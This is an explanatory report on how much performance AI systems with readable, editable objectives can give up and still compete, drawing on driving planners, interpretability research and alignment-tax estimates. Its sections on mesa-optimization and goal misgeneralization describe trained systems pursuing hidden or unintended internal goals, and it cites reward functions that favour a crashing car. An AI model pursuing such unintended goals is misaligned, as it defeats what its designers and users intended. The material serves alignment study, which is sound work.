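# How large a performance penalty AI designs with inspectable objectives can bear under competition

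## What is an inspectable objective, and why might it cost performance?

An AI system that chooses actions needs some way of ranking them. In some systems, the ranking comes from an inspectable objective, a separate part such as a scoring formula that engineers can read and change. In others, it comes from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers ("weights") that an automatic training process adjusts, and no part of the network is labelled as the goal. People who work on AI safety like inspectable objectives because they can check what a system aims at before they let it act. But if systems with inspectable objectives do their jobs worse than their rivals, customers may buy the rivals, and the inspectable systems will fall out of use even if the case for them is good. How much worse they can be before that happens depends on buyers, insurers, courts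 and regulators.

Self-driving cars provide examples of both kinds doing the same job. A driving planner is software that uses the traffic around a car to plan its path for the next few seconds. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed, a planner that uses a written score. It finds the centre line of the lane along the route and lays out 15 candidate paths: five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, each at three sideways positions a metre apart. It simulates each candidate over four seconds, assuming that every other road user keeps its present speed and direction, and scores the outcome. The car takes the path with the highest score. If it would hit something within two seconds even on that path, it makes an emergency stop instead.

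The score has terms for collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort, the speed limit and staying within the drivable area, as *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) lists them. It closely follows the scoring rule of nuPlan, the driving simulator in which Dauner and colleagues ran their tests, and that rule has the form

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

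where the $s_j$ are marks for things like comfort and progress, the $w_j$ are their weights, and the $m_i$ are penalties for things like causing a collision or leaving the road. Because the penalties multiply, a crash usually takes the whole score to zero, however comfortable the ride was up to then. Someone who thinks comfort counts for too much can change one number and run the planner again. (Engineers call a formula of this kind a cost function when low values are good. Apart from the sign it is the same thing.)

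*EMMA* (2024) describes a planner from the robotaxi company Waymo. One network, built on Google's Gemini model, takes camera images, the car's recent movements and a driving intent, and predicts the points the car will pass through. It has no separate score, so an engineer who thinks the car passes cyclists too closely has no number to change and has to alter the training, then check the result.

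### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

The network does have a written objective, the one its developers trained it on. Dauner and colleagues also built a small learned planner, PDM-Open, and trained it to minimise the distance between its predicted path and the path a human driver took. Anyone can read that formula, but it is used only in training, not when the car drives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that, in general, what a network does after training depends on its internal workings and no longer on the objective that selected it.

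They go on to ask what those workings might be. A network could turn out to contain a search process of its own, one that looks through possible actions for those that do best on some internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization, and they write the relation between the two objectives as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

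Training picks the weights $\theta$ whose behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores highest on the training objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The internal objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ produces that behaviour, but training scores only the behaviour, so any internal objective that leads to the same behaviour on the training examples does equally well. Inner alignment is the problem of making the internal objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the older problem of making the training objective match what the designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the toy case of a program that earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, and the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

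In 2019 this was theory, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then collected examples of a closely related failure in working deep learning systems. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal that gave good results in training but gives bad ones in new situations. This can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to head for the end of the level.

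Many networks may contain no goal in any useful sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything, and a driving network might likewise be a large bundle of habits. Such a network would still have no objective for anyone to read, so the case against relying on the training objective holds whether or not mesa-optimization occurs.

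So the definition has to depend on what happens when the system runs. An *inspectable-objective design* keeps its objective in a separate part that people can read and edit, and consults that part to choose actions. An *end-to-end trained system* uses a single learned network to map inputs to actions, with no separate objective to read when it runs. A practical test is whether editing the objective in the finished system, without retraining, changes its behaviour. PDM-Closed passes this test. A network that learned to drive from a reward function fails, even if its developers published every term of the reward. A chatbot also fails if its developers trained it with a separate scoring model but left that model out of the product.

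### The degrees in between

Few real systems sit at either end. PDM-Closed is close to the inspectable end, since people wrote its terms and chose its weights. Planners that learn their cost function from recordings of human driving, which Dauner and colleagues call cost-based imitation learning, are a step further away. In the more readable versions, engineers choose the terms and training only fits the weights, so a person can look up how many seconds of delay the planner trades against a given amount of discomfort, and can change the figure. Other versions learn a map of costs over the road ahead, which lets a person see where the car will avoid going but not why.

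The learned critic, a network that scores candidate plans, is further along the range. It meets half of the definition because it is a separate part that the system consults at run time. People can test it on their own plans and compare the scores, but they cannot read it like a formula, and they have to retrain it to change it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a design of this type, with a hand-coded search on top of a model that predicts the training objective, as a way to avoid some inner alignment problems. They add that the training data still do not determine how the critic will score plans in unfamiliar situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the critic has a consistent bias, improving the part of the system that predicts the world can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

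With a validation layer, by contrast, a learned network proposes the plan, and a separate component checks it against written rules and can reject it. The rules are readable, but they only prohibit certain behavior, and the network's basis for choosing among acceptable plans stays in its weights. Other combinations are harder to classify. In *LLM-Assist* (2024), PDM-Closed drives by default, and a planner based on a language model is used only when the best score from PDM-Closed's written scoring function falls below a threshold. *Mosaic* (2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with post-processing.

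Whether a hybrid counts as an inspectable-objective design depends on which part ultimately controls the steering and brakes. Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned network to PDM-Closed. The network corrects only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, while the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds. The network therefore improved the system's scores for predicting where a human would drive without changing how the car drove. For this report's purposes, PDM-Hybrid is an inspectable-objective design, despite its name.

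### What inspection does not give

A readable objective can still be badly wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications on training cars by reward and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher total.

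They then asked how often a car could crash before the formula rated driving no better than staying parked. The calculation takes one line. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Take invented figures of 100 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying put. The equation gives $p = 1/3$, so this formula, which looks as if it takes crashes seriously, is content with a car that crashes on two trips out of three. The seven published formulas that preferred the crash to staying parked are laxer still, since they would accept a car that crashed on every trip. The other two do set a limit, but none of the nine required driving as safe as that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine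 came from work on a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not answer to road standards.)

These were training rewards, which no car used at run time. Knox and colleagues say their checks apply equally to the cost functions of planners, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise extends its criticisms to the objective functions in modular driving software, which splits driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Neither paper measures how common such errors are in the planners that companies deploy. The finding also counts in favor of inspectable objectives, because Knox and colleagues found the faults by arithmetic, without driving anywhere, and nobody could run the same audit on EMMA.

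A planner can drive badly even when the terms of its objective seem reasonable. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed in simulations of rare situations. PDM-Closed did better overall than the other planners, but its benchmark score was only 42%. It stopped behind parked cars when it should have gone around them, and in one scene with jaywalkers it avoided a collision by swerving past the pedestrians at high speed. Its objective has the same terms that looked reasonable above, but it can only choose among the candidates it generates, and 15 variations on following a lane will not always include a good one. Part of the performance penalty of these designs comes from limits like this, which lie outside the objective.

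That machinery may also be opaque. In nuPlan, the simulator gives PDM-Closed a detailed map and the true position of every road user. In a real car, a neural network would have to supply the positions, and if it missed a pedestrian, the collision term would add no penalty for hitting them, however heavily the engineers had weighted it. Prediction raises the same problem. *Robust Planning* replaces PDM-Closed's assumption of constant speed with a generative network, trained on about 160,000 scenes, that produces ten possible futures for every candidate path, eight of them deliberately hostile. The planner then calculates each path's expected cost over those futures. The cost function is as easy to read as before, but the planner now applies it to events that a network generated. This may well be a good trade, but an inspectable objective does little to guarantee that the rest of the car is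 inspectable.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call what a developer gives up to get a safer system the "alignment tax". Christiano (2019) used the phrase in a talk at that year's Effective Altruism Global conference, which he posted as *AI alignment landscape*. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, which treats the talk as the first recorded use, quotes him describing the penalty "that I incur if I insist on alignment" and notes that he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that was less, than one that took every shortcut. One of his many reasons applies directly to readable objectives. He argued that developers cannot simply use an enormous neural network in the parts of a system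 that people must be able to trust, because it would not be transparent enough.

According to LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax, the tax could in principle range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the whole value of the system. Christiano distinguishes persuading developers to accept the tax from doing research that lowers it. Such research includes improving types of algorithm that are already easy to align, such as inspectable planners.

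In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separates three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline, which Leike shows can also be expressed as extra computing. This tax can be negative, as with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which most customers preferred to GPT-3, the model it was built on. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, which Leike roughly guessed for InstructGPT at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay from alignment work, which took about nine months for GPT-3 and around three once the team could reuse its tools.

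In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the task about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. Which of these matters depends on how quickly the competition is decided. If the first system to pass some threshold improves itself fast enough to win outright, a design that is twice as capable at half the price still loses by arriving 100 days late. In an economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and small differences in price and quality have time to decide the outcome.

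Readable planners can fall short on any of these. Writing and tuning a score takes engineers' time, and simulating 15 candidates takes computing time. In tests by Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Closed needed 91 milliseconds per plan and PDM-Open needed 7, although one of the learned planners needed 100. In this report, *performance penalty* means how far an inspectable-objective design falls short of the best rival design on the same task at the same cost. It is narrower than the alignment tax and slightly different in kind, because a system can have a readable objective without being aligned, as with the seven reward functions that favoured a crash.

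Suppose a company could sell either of two systems for the same job, and the one with the inspectable objective performs somewhat worse. The *break-even penalty* is the largest performance shortfall at which the company or its customers would still choose that system. It is zero if buyers pay only for performance. It rises if an inspectable objective brings other benefits, such as cheaper insurance, a stronger position in court, or a licence to sell at all. The question is how far these benefits can raise the break-even penalty, and whether that is enough to cover the actual performance penalty of inspectable designs.

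## Where does the penalty come from, and must there be one?

A large enough network could in principle copy the choices of any readable planner, but a planner with a short written formula can't copy every network. So with unlimited data, computation and training skill, the performance penalty could fall to zero but never below it. In practice all three are limited, and a readable design can then perform better than a network. Readable designs tend to lose performance because the written objective leaves out something people care about, the parts of the system pass each other too little information, searching through plans takes time, and separately built parts gain less from extra data than a network trained as a whole.

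### What the objective leaves out

A car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and its planner has four options. The planner adds up delay, discomfort and crash risk for each and picks the option with the lowest total. Its engineers forgot that a car passing very close frightens a cyclist even if nobody gets hurt. The numbers are invented and all in the same units.

| Action | Delay | Discomfort | Crash risk | Written cost | Fright (left out) | True cost |
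|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now, close | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Wait for a gap, pass wide | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Follow the cyclist | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Stop | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The planner passes close because that option has the lowest written cost, 3. Its true cost is 12, while waiting for a gap would have cost 7, so the missing term loses 5 units. Once the engineers add the term, the planner waits and the loss is zero. The term's weight doesn't need to be precise, since any value between about 0.4 and 9 leads to the same choice.

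How much this penalizes the planner depends on its rival. Suppose a network trained on recordings of considerate drivers waits nine times in ten and passes close the tenth time. Nobody wrote a fright term for the network either, but it learned from the drivers to wait most of the time. Its average true cost is 7.5, so the readable planner has a penalty of 4.5 before the fix and −0.5 after it.

With a better search, the planner finds a fifth option, squeezing past without slowing down, which has a written cost of 2 and a true cost of 16. If the fright term is still missing, the planner takes this option and the loss rises from 5 to 9, even though only the search changed.

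*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the objective mentions only some of the attributes. If optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In the paper's example, a system recommends content, and people value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that optimizes only the first two raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

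They also work out when the damage has no limit. Roughly, this happens when gains in other attributes cannot make up for an unlimited loss of one, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough. But the theorem assumes that the objective never changes. If people revise it periodically as conditions change, optimization can keep producing value, which is a good argument for objectives that people can edit. A wrong term in the objective can do as much harm as a missing one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In its main example, even a small reward for the step can make it optimal to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

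### What gets lost between the parts

A written score can use only what the car's perception software passes to it. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label. A child watching a ball roll into the road and an adult reading a phone might both reach the planner as "pedestrian".

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) adds that modules also lose information by filtering and thresholding. If a detector is 40% sure that it sees a pedestrian and reports only what it is at least 50% sure of, the planner receives nothing, though a 40% chance of a pedestrian is ample reason to slow down. In symbols, if $x$ is the sensor data, $g(x)$ is what the interface passes on, $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ measures error, then

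$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \;\ge\; \min_h \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(h(x), y\big)$$

The best decision the planner can make from the summary is at most as good as the best it could make from the raw data. The two are equally good when the summary keeps everything relevant to the decision. Otherwise, improving the planner cannot make up the difference.

Some end-to-end networks have a similar problem. *MOJITO* (2026) describes many of them as having two stages, where the planning stage receives a compressed summary of the scene and cannot go back to the sensor data for more. Only the difference between the two designs' losses counts towards the penalty.

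### Search time and separate training

A plain end-to-end network produces a path in one pass, without simulating and scoring candidates. PDM-Closed takes 91 milliseconds per plan, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 2.5 metres. PDM-Open takes 7 milliseconds, or about 20 centimetres of travel. Deeper search quickly requires much more computation. A planner that chose again among 15 options every second for four seconds would face 15⁴, or 50,625, combinations, so practical planners have to discard most of them without examining them. But networks can also use extra computing time. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that driving models improved when they spent more computation at run time, so a readable planner's strongest competitor may not be the fastest network.

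In a jointly trained network, an error in the final path adjusts weights all the way back to the ones that process the images. A separately trained detector is optimized only for detection, and its training may penalize a missed parked car behind the vehicle as much as a missed child in front of it. *Trends in Motion Prediction* says that parts trained this way end up poorly suited to the later parts, and *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists errors that compound from module to module among the results. A hand-written score has no weights to train, so more driving data will not improve it unless engineers study the data and rewrite the score. Meanwhile, rival learned models keep improving with more training. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the models' error fell along a power law as training computation grew.

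### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejected as a myth the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her argument is about prediction rather than action, and it rests mainly on tables whose columns record meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests. She argues that when such data is properly prepared, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than short lists of rules.

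Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences. The two had similar rates of correct and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because it is a neural network, so the comparison is better evidence about complexity than about deep learning. Rudin admits that readable models can take more work, because finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem and choosing the features takes expertise.

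Some of the replies include measurements. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with a readable additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. The black box ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, and the additive model did so 90.0% of the time. The paper calls this "a real accuracy cost" and recommends keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. Rudin had already objected that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that its users cannot tell which cases those are. Engineers also cannot change the model by editing an explanation of it.

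Other evidence on tabular data points to small gaps between readable and opaque models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, where opaque models were more accurate than readable ones by a limited margin. The largest of these benchmarks, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), does not measure this gap, because it compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets with each other and not with black boxes. It did find that methods that search for the simplest structure took significantly longer to train.

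The argument weakens when inputs matter mainly in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Camera images are an extreme case, because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. For a self-driving car, her argument is therefore more convincing for the planner, which works with positions and speeds, than for the part that derives them from images.

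### What named concepts cost

Researchers have measured the performance loss from a readable interface most directly in concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict a list of human-named concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then predict the answer from that list alone. Researchers can isolate the loss at the interface by training the same network with and without the list. However, these models do not have an inspectable objective, because the list shows what the system has recognized, not its goal.

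*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 named attributes. It trained one part of the model to predict the attributes and another to predict the species from them, either separately or jointly. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version on photographs of objects and places, and used a black-box model as a teacher to narrow the performance gap between the two.

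| Test | Accuracy with concepts | Accuracy without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, separate training (Koh and colleagues) | 76.0% | 82.5% | 6.5 |
| Birds, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | 80.1% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| 100 kinds of object (Tapli and colleagues) | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
| 365 kinds of place (Tapli and colleagues) | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |

On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found no penalty. The typical error was 0.418 grades with concepts and 0.441 without, on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists use the ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, to assign the grade, so the list left out little that mattered. A list that complete is much harder to write for kinds of place.

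The penalty depends on the design as much as on the task. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested several designs on the same bird photographs. A black box scored 81.7%, and a design that passes on a whole vector of numbers for each concept scored 81.8%. Two designs with more readable final steps scored 70.4% and 19.8%, and another design did no better than guessing.

A small gap can also mean that the bottleneck is not working. Many recent designs compute the concepts from the image features $f(x)$ with one table of weights, $W_c$, and the answer from the concepts with another, $W_f$. But $W_f W_c f(x)$ equals $W f(x)$ for a single table $W$, so the model can work as an ordinary black box regardless of how its concepts are labeled. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, the models still classified objects with more than 85% accuracy.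 After they added a nonlinear step that blocks this shortcut, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

Even then, information can leak through the concept scores. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that passing on exact probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers raises accuracy but also lets the network encode other information in those probabilities. *Chat-CBM* (2025) prevents this by passing concepts on as words, but its model can then express less when the list of concepts is incomplete. Designers can also add a side channel that bypasses the concepts, as *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes, but part of the answer then comes from a source people can't read.

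Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the lowest recent penalties in *AnyBottle*, which lets a black box choose the concepts. The method starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns found inside an image network. It repeatedly adds the pattern that best explains the remaining disagreement with the black box, and names the patterns only at the end. Across six image datasets, the average penalty was 0.4 points, with about 145 concepts per task. On two text datasets, it was 0.2 points or less when the black box was a trained classifier. However, the concepts are ones the network already used, and if the black box relies on a misleading shortcut, the readable version copies it. People can at least look through about 145 concepts for such shortcuts.

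### Can the penalty be negative?

Engineers often say that readable, separate parts make a system better because they make it easier to fix. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits modular driving software with simpler debugging and parts that teams can replace independently. In Rudin's work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were simple.

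Koh and colleagues measured several such gains. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared with one kind of scene in training and another in the test. The ordinary network had learned to rely on the background and got 63% of the birds wrong, while the concept models got 48–50% wrong. On the x-rays, one of the concept models needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. When the researchers replaced two predicted concepts with the true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, though this assumes that whoever supplies those values is always right.

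They also worked out why a bottleneck can save data. In a simple linear model where the answer depends on $d$ inputs only through $k$ concepts, the extra error from learning on limited data satisfies, for large training sets,

$$\frac{\text{extra error with concepts}}{\text{extra error without}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

where $r$ is the noise in the concepts divided by the noise in the answers, both measured as variances. With ten inputs per concept and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers (invented figures), the ratio is at most 0.18. The advantage depends on having the right concepts, and it matters less as data become plentiful, because the extra error shrinks for both models.

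Editing can also fail. In the same experiments, a model trained with too much weight on the final answer got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. The separately trained x-ray model was a little less accurate than the others before any corrections but the most accurate once all the concepts had been corrected, so training that reduces the penalty can also make a system harder to correct. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested ways of correcting language models through their internal representations, and concluded that the methods could not fix the models' errors even though the representations were nearly perfect. A hand-written cost function avoids this problem because the planner always uses whatever number the engineer types in.

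### What happens as models improve

The penalty from search should shrink as chips get faster, at least for a fixed number of candidates. The loss at the interface should also shrink as perception improves and longer lists of concepts become practical. Tapli and colleagues offer some evidence on object photographs. With their best source of concept scores, moving from an older image network to a much stronger one cut the gap from 1.2 points to 0.4. With a weaker source, the gap fell from 5.7 to 3.0, although another newer network still had a gap of 5.7.

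The disadvantage of separate training is harder to predict. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without a built-in layer of concepts and found that the layer imposed a small penalty, which stayed constant over a thousandfold range of computation. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models that had used 2–16 times as much computation. But they kept a channel that bypasses the concepts, because removing it reduced capability too much, and they could not reliably steer a late version of the model through its concepts. The layer also benefited from being trained together with the rest of the network. A hand-written score does not, so its disadvantage should grow as rivals learn from more data, unless engineers keep revising it.

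If the objective stays the same, omissions should also do more harm as planners get stronger, because a stronger planner finds more ways to exploit them. How fast people can find and add the missing terms depends on the task. A driving planner needs fairly few terms, and people learn of many missing ones from crashes and complaints. A general-purpose assistant would need terms for almost everything its users care about, and nobody has written them all down.

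## How is a performance penalty turned into money or time, and when can it be borne?

A company can't directly compare a benchmark score with an insurance premium, so it has to express a performance penalty in money or time before it can decide whether the penalty is worth bearing.

### Paying with extra computation

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* expresses a performance penalty as extra inference compute, the computation a model uses each time someone gives it a task. If an aligned model needs T% more of it to match the unaligned model's performance, Leike calls that a T% tax. The aligned model can use the extra compute for "best-of-n", where it makes n attempts and the user gets the best one. If every task needs best-of-2, the tax is 100%. If a tenth of tasks need best-of-4, Leike puts the tax at 40%. By his definition it should be 30%, because the average task takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1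 × 4 = 1.3 attempts, while the unaligned model needs one.

Computation costs money, so the tax becomes a price difference. Leike judged in 2022 that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He thought companies could not afford large taxes unless someone enforced the same standards on all of them. As an example, he noted that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and that those two then spread more widely. This is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because the products differed in other ways too. A 10% tax also need not raise the price by 10%, since compute is only part of a company's costs. If compute makes up 40% of the cost of a service (an invented share), a 10% tax raises the total cost by 4%.

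A developer can bear a much larger penalty in work that it does not sell. Leike considers using AI systems to do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for developing the next model, a penalty that adds 1,000% to that cost would raise it to 11% of the budget, which a developer might well accept.

Extra computation does not always close the performance gap for designs with inspectable objectives. It allows more search, but search cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed or add a term missing from the score. In such cases T has no finite value, and the company has to pay for better perception or for engineers' time.

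Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, took a different route and gave the tax a mathematical definition. It treats a network's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving the point in one direction, $v$, makes the model safer, and moving it in certain other directions changes its capabilities. The tax rate is

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $P_C v$ is the part of it that lies within the space of capability directions. At $\tau = 0$, safety and capability have nothing to do with each other, and safety is free. At $\tau = 1$, every gain in safety changes capability. In between, a developer can still get a share $\sqrt{1-\tau}$ of the largest possible safety gain without touching capability. If $v$ makes an angle of 60° with the capability space, $\tau$ is 0.25 and the free share is 87%.

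Young also splits the tax into a part that can shrink as models get larger and a part that remains because some skills overlap with the danger itself. For example, persuading people and manipulating them may both rely on modelling what a reader believes. The theory assumes that networks represent safety and capability as directions of this kind. It covers only small changes to one trained network, not the replacement of a network with a planner that has a written score, and it does not convert the tax into money.

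### Paying with time

A penalty can also take the form of a delay. Suppose an inspectable design needs $k$ times as much training compute as its best rival to reach the same capability. If developers' effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the inspectable design reaches today's leading level once growth has supplied the missing factor, when $g^t = k$. Solving for $t$ and converting to months gives the capability lag:

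$$\text{months} = \frac{12 \ln k}{\ln g}$$

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the savings from software grow 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. Multiplying 5 by 10 gives an annual growth factor of $g = 50$ for effective compute. Other estimates of software progress are lower, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of roughly 3–4× a year.

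| Software progress per year | g, with compute growing 5× | Lag for k = 2 | Lag for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 3.6 months | 12.0 months |
| 3× | 15 | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 10× (best guess) | 50 | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 50× | 250 | 1.5 months | 5.0 months |

A design that needs twice the compute is probably two or three months behind, and one that needs ten times as much is five months to a year behind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would put the lag for the second design at just under five months.

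These lags would lengthen if growth slowed. Training costs have been rising 3.5× a year, so much of the growth in compute comes from spending. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which improves by about 49% a year, and $g$ would fall to about 15 even if software progress stayed at 10× a year. Ho adds that some software gains appear only at large scale, so software progress might slow too.

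The formula also assumes that $k$ stays fixed, as it roughly did for Madsen and colleagues' concept layer. For a hand-written score, $k$ would probably rise, and the lag would rise with it.

Training and inference compute are not interchangeable, so a 100% tax in Leike's sense is not the same as $k = 2$. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every use. Doubling a billion-dollar training run adds a billion dollars however many customers there are. Doubling inference adds very little for a model with few users and could add far more than a billion dollars for a popular one. Extra inference can also delay the response, which is unacceptable when the model is driving a car. Extra attempts help most when somebody can tell which one is right, as with a computer program that has tests to pass. Cheaper chips do not remove the inference penalty, because the rival's costs fall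 just as fast.

### The break-even condition

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, writes the profit of a firm that uses an AI model as its sales minus production costs, safety-related costs, the fee for the model and the firm's own spending on safety. Similar bookkeeping gives a condition for choosing an inspectable-objective design. Let $v$ be what a system's work is worth to buyers in a year, $c$ the cost of producing and running it, $a$ the accident costs that its maker or operator can expect to pay, and $r$ the cost of complying with the law. With $I$ for the inspectable design and $E$ for its end-to-end rival, the inspectable design is at least as good a choice when

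$$v_I - c_I - a_I - r_I \;\ge\; v_E - c_E - a_E - r_E$$

which rearranges to

$$v_E - v_I \;\le\; (c_E - c_I) + (a_E - a_I) + (r_E - r_I)$$

The left side is the value buyers lose to lower performance. The right side is what the inspectable design saves on production, accidents and compliance, and any of these savings can be negative. The break-even penalty is the shortfall at which the two sides are equal. Accident costs count only if the company has to pay them, so how far $a_E$ exceeds $a_I$ depends on liability law and insurers.

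Take a port that needs trucks to move trailers around its yard. All the figures are invented, and they are per truck per year.

| | End-to-end truck | Inspectable truck | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailers moved | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Value at €10 each | €100,000 | €90,000 | €95,000 |
| Production and running | €30,000 | €31,000 | €72,000 |
| Expected accident costs | €10,000 | €6,000 | €8,000 |
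| Compliance | €6,000 | €3,000 | €0 |
| Left over | €54,000 | €50,000 | €15,000 |

The inspectable truck costs €6,000 less overall, which is the value of moving 600 trailers, so its break-even penalty is 6%. It moves 10% fewer trailers than the end-to-end truck, so the port buys the end-to-end truck and is €4,000 better off.

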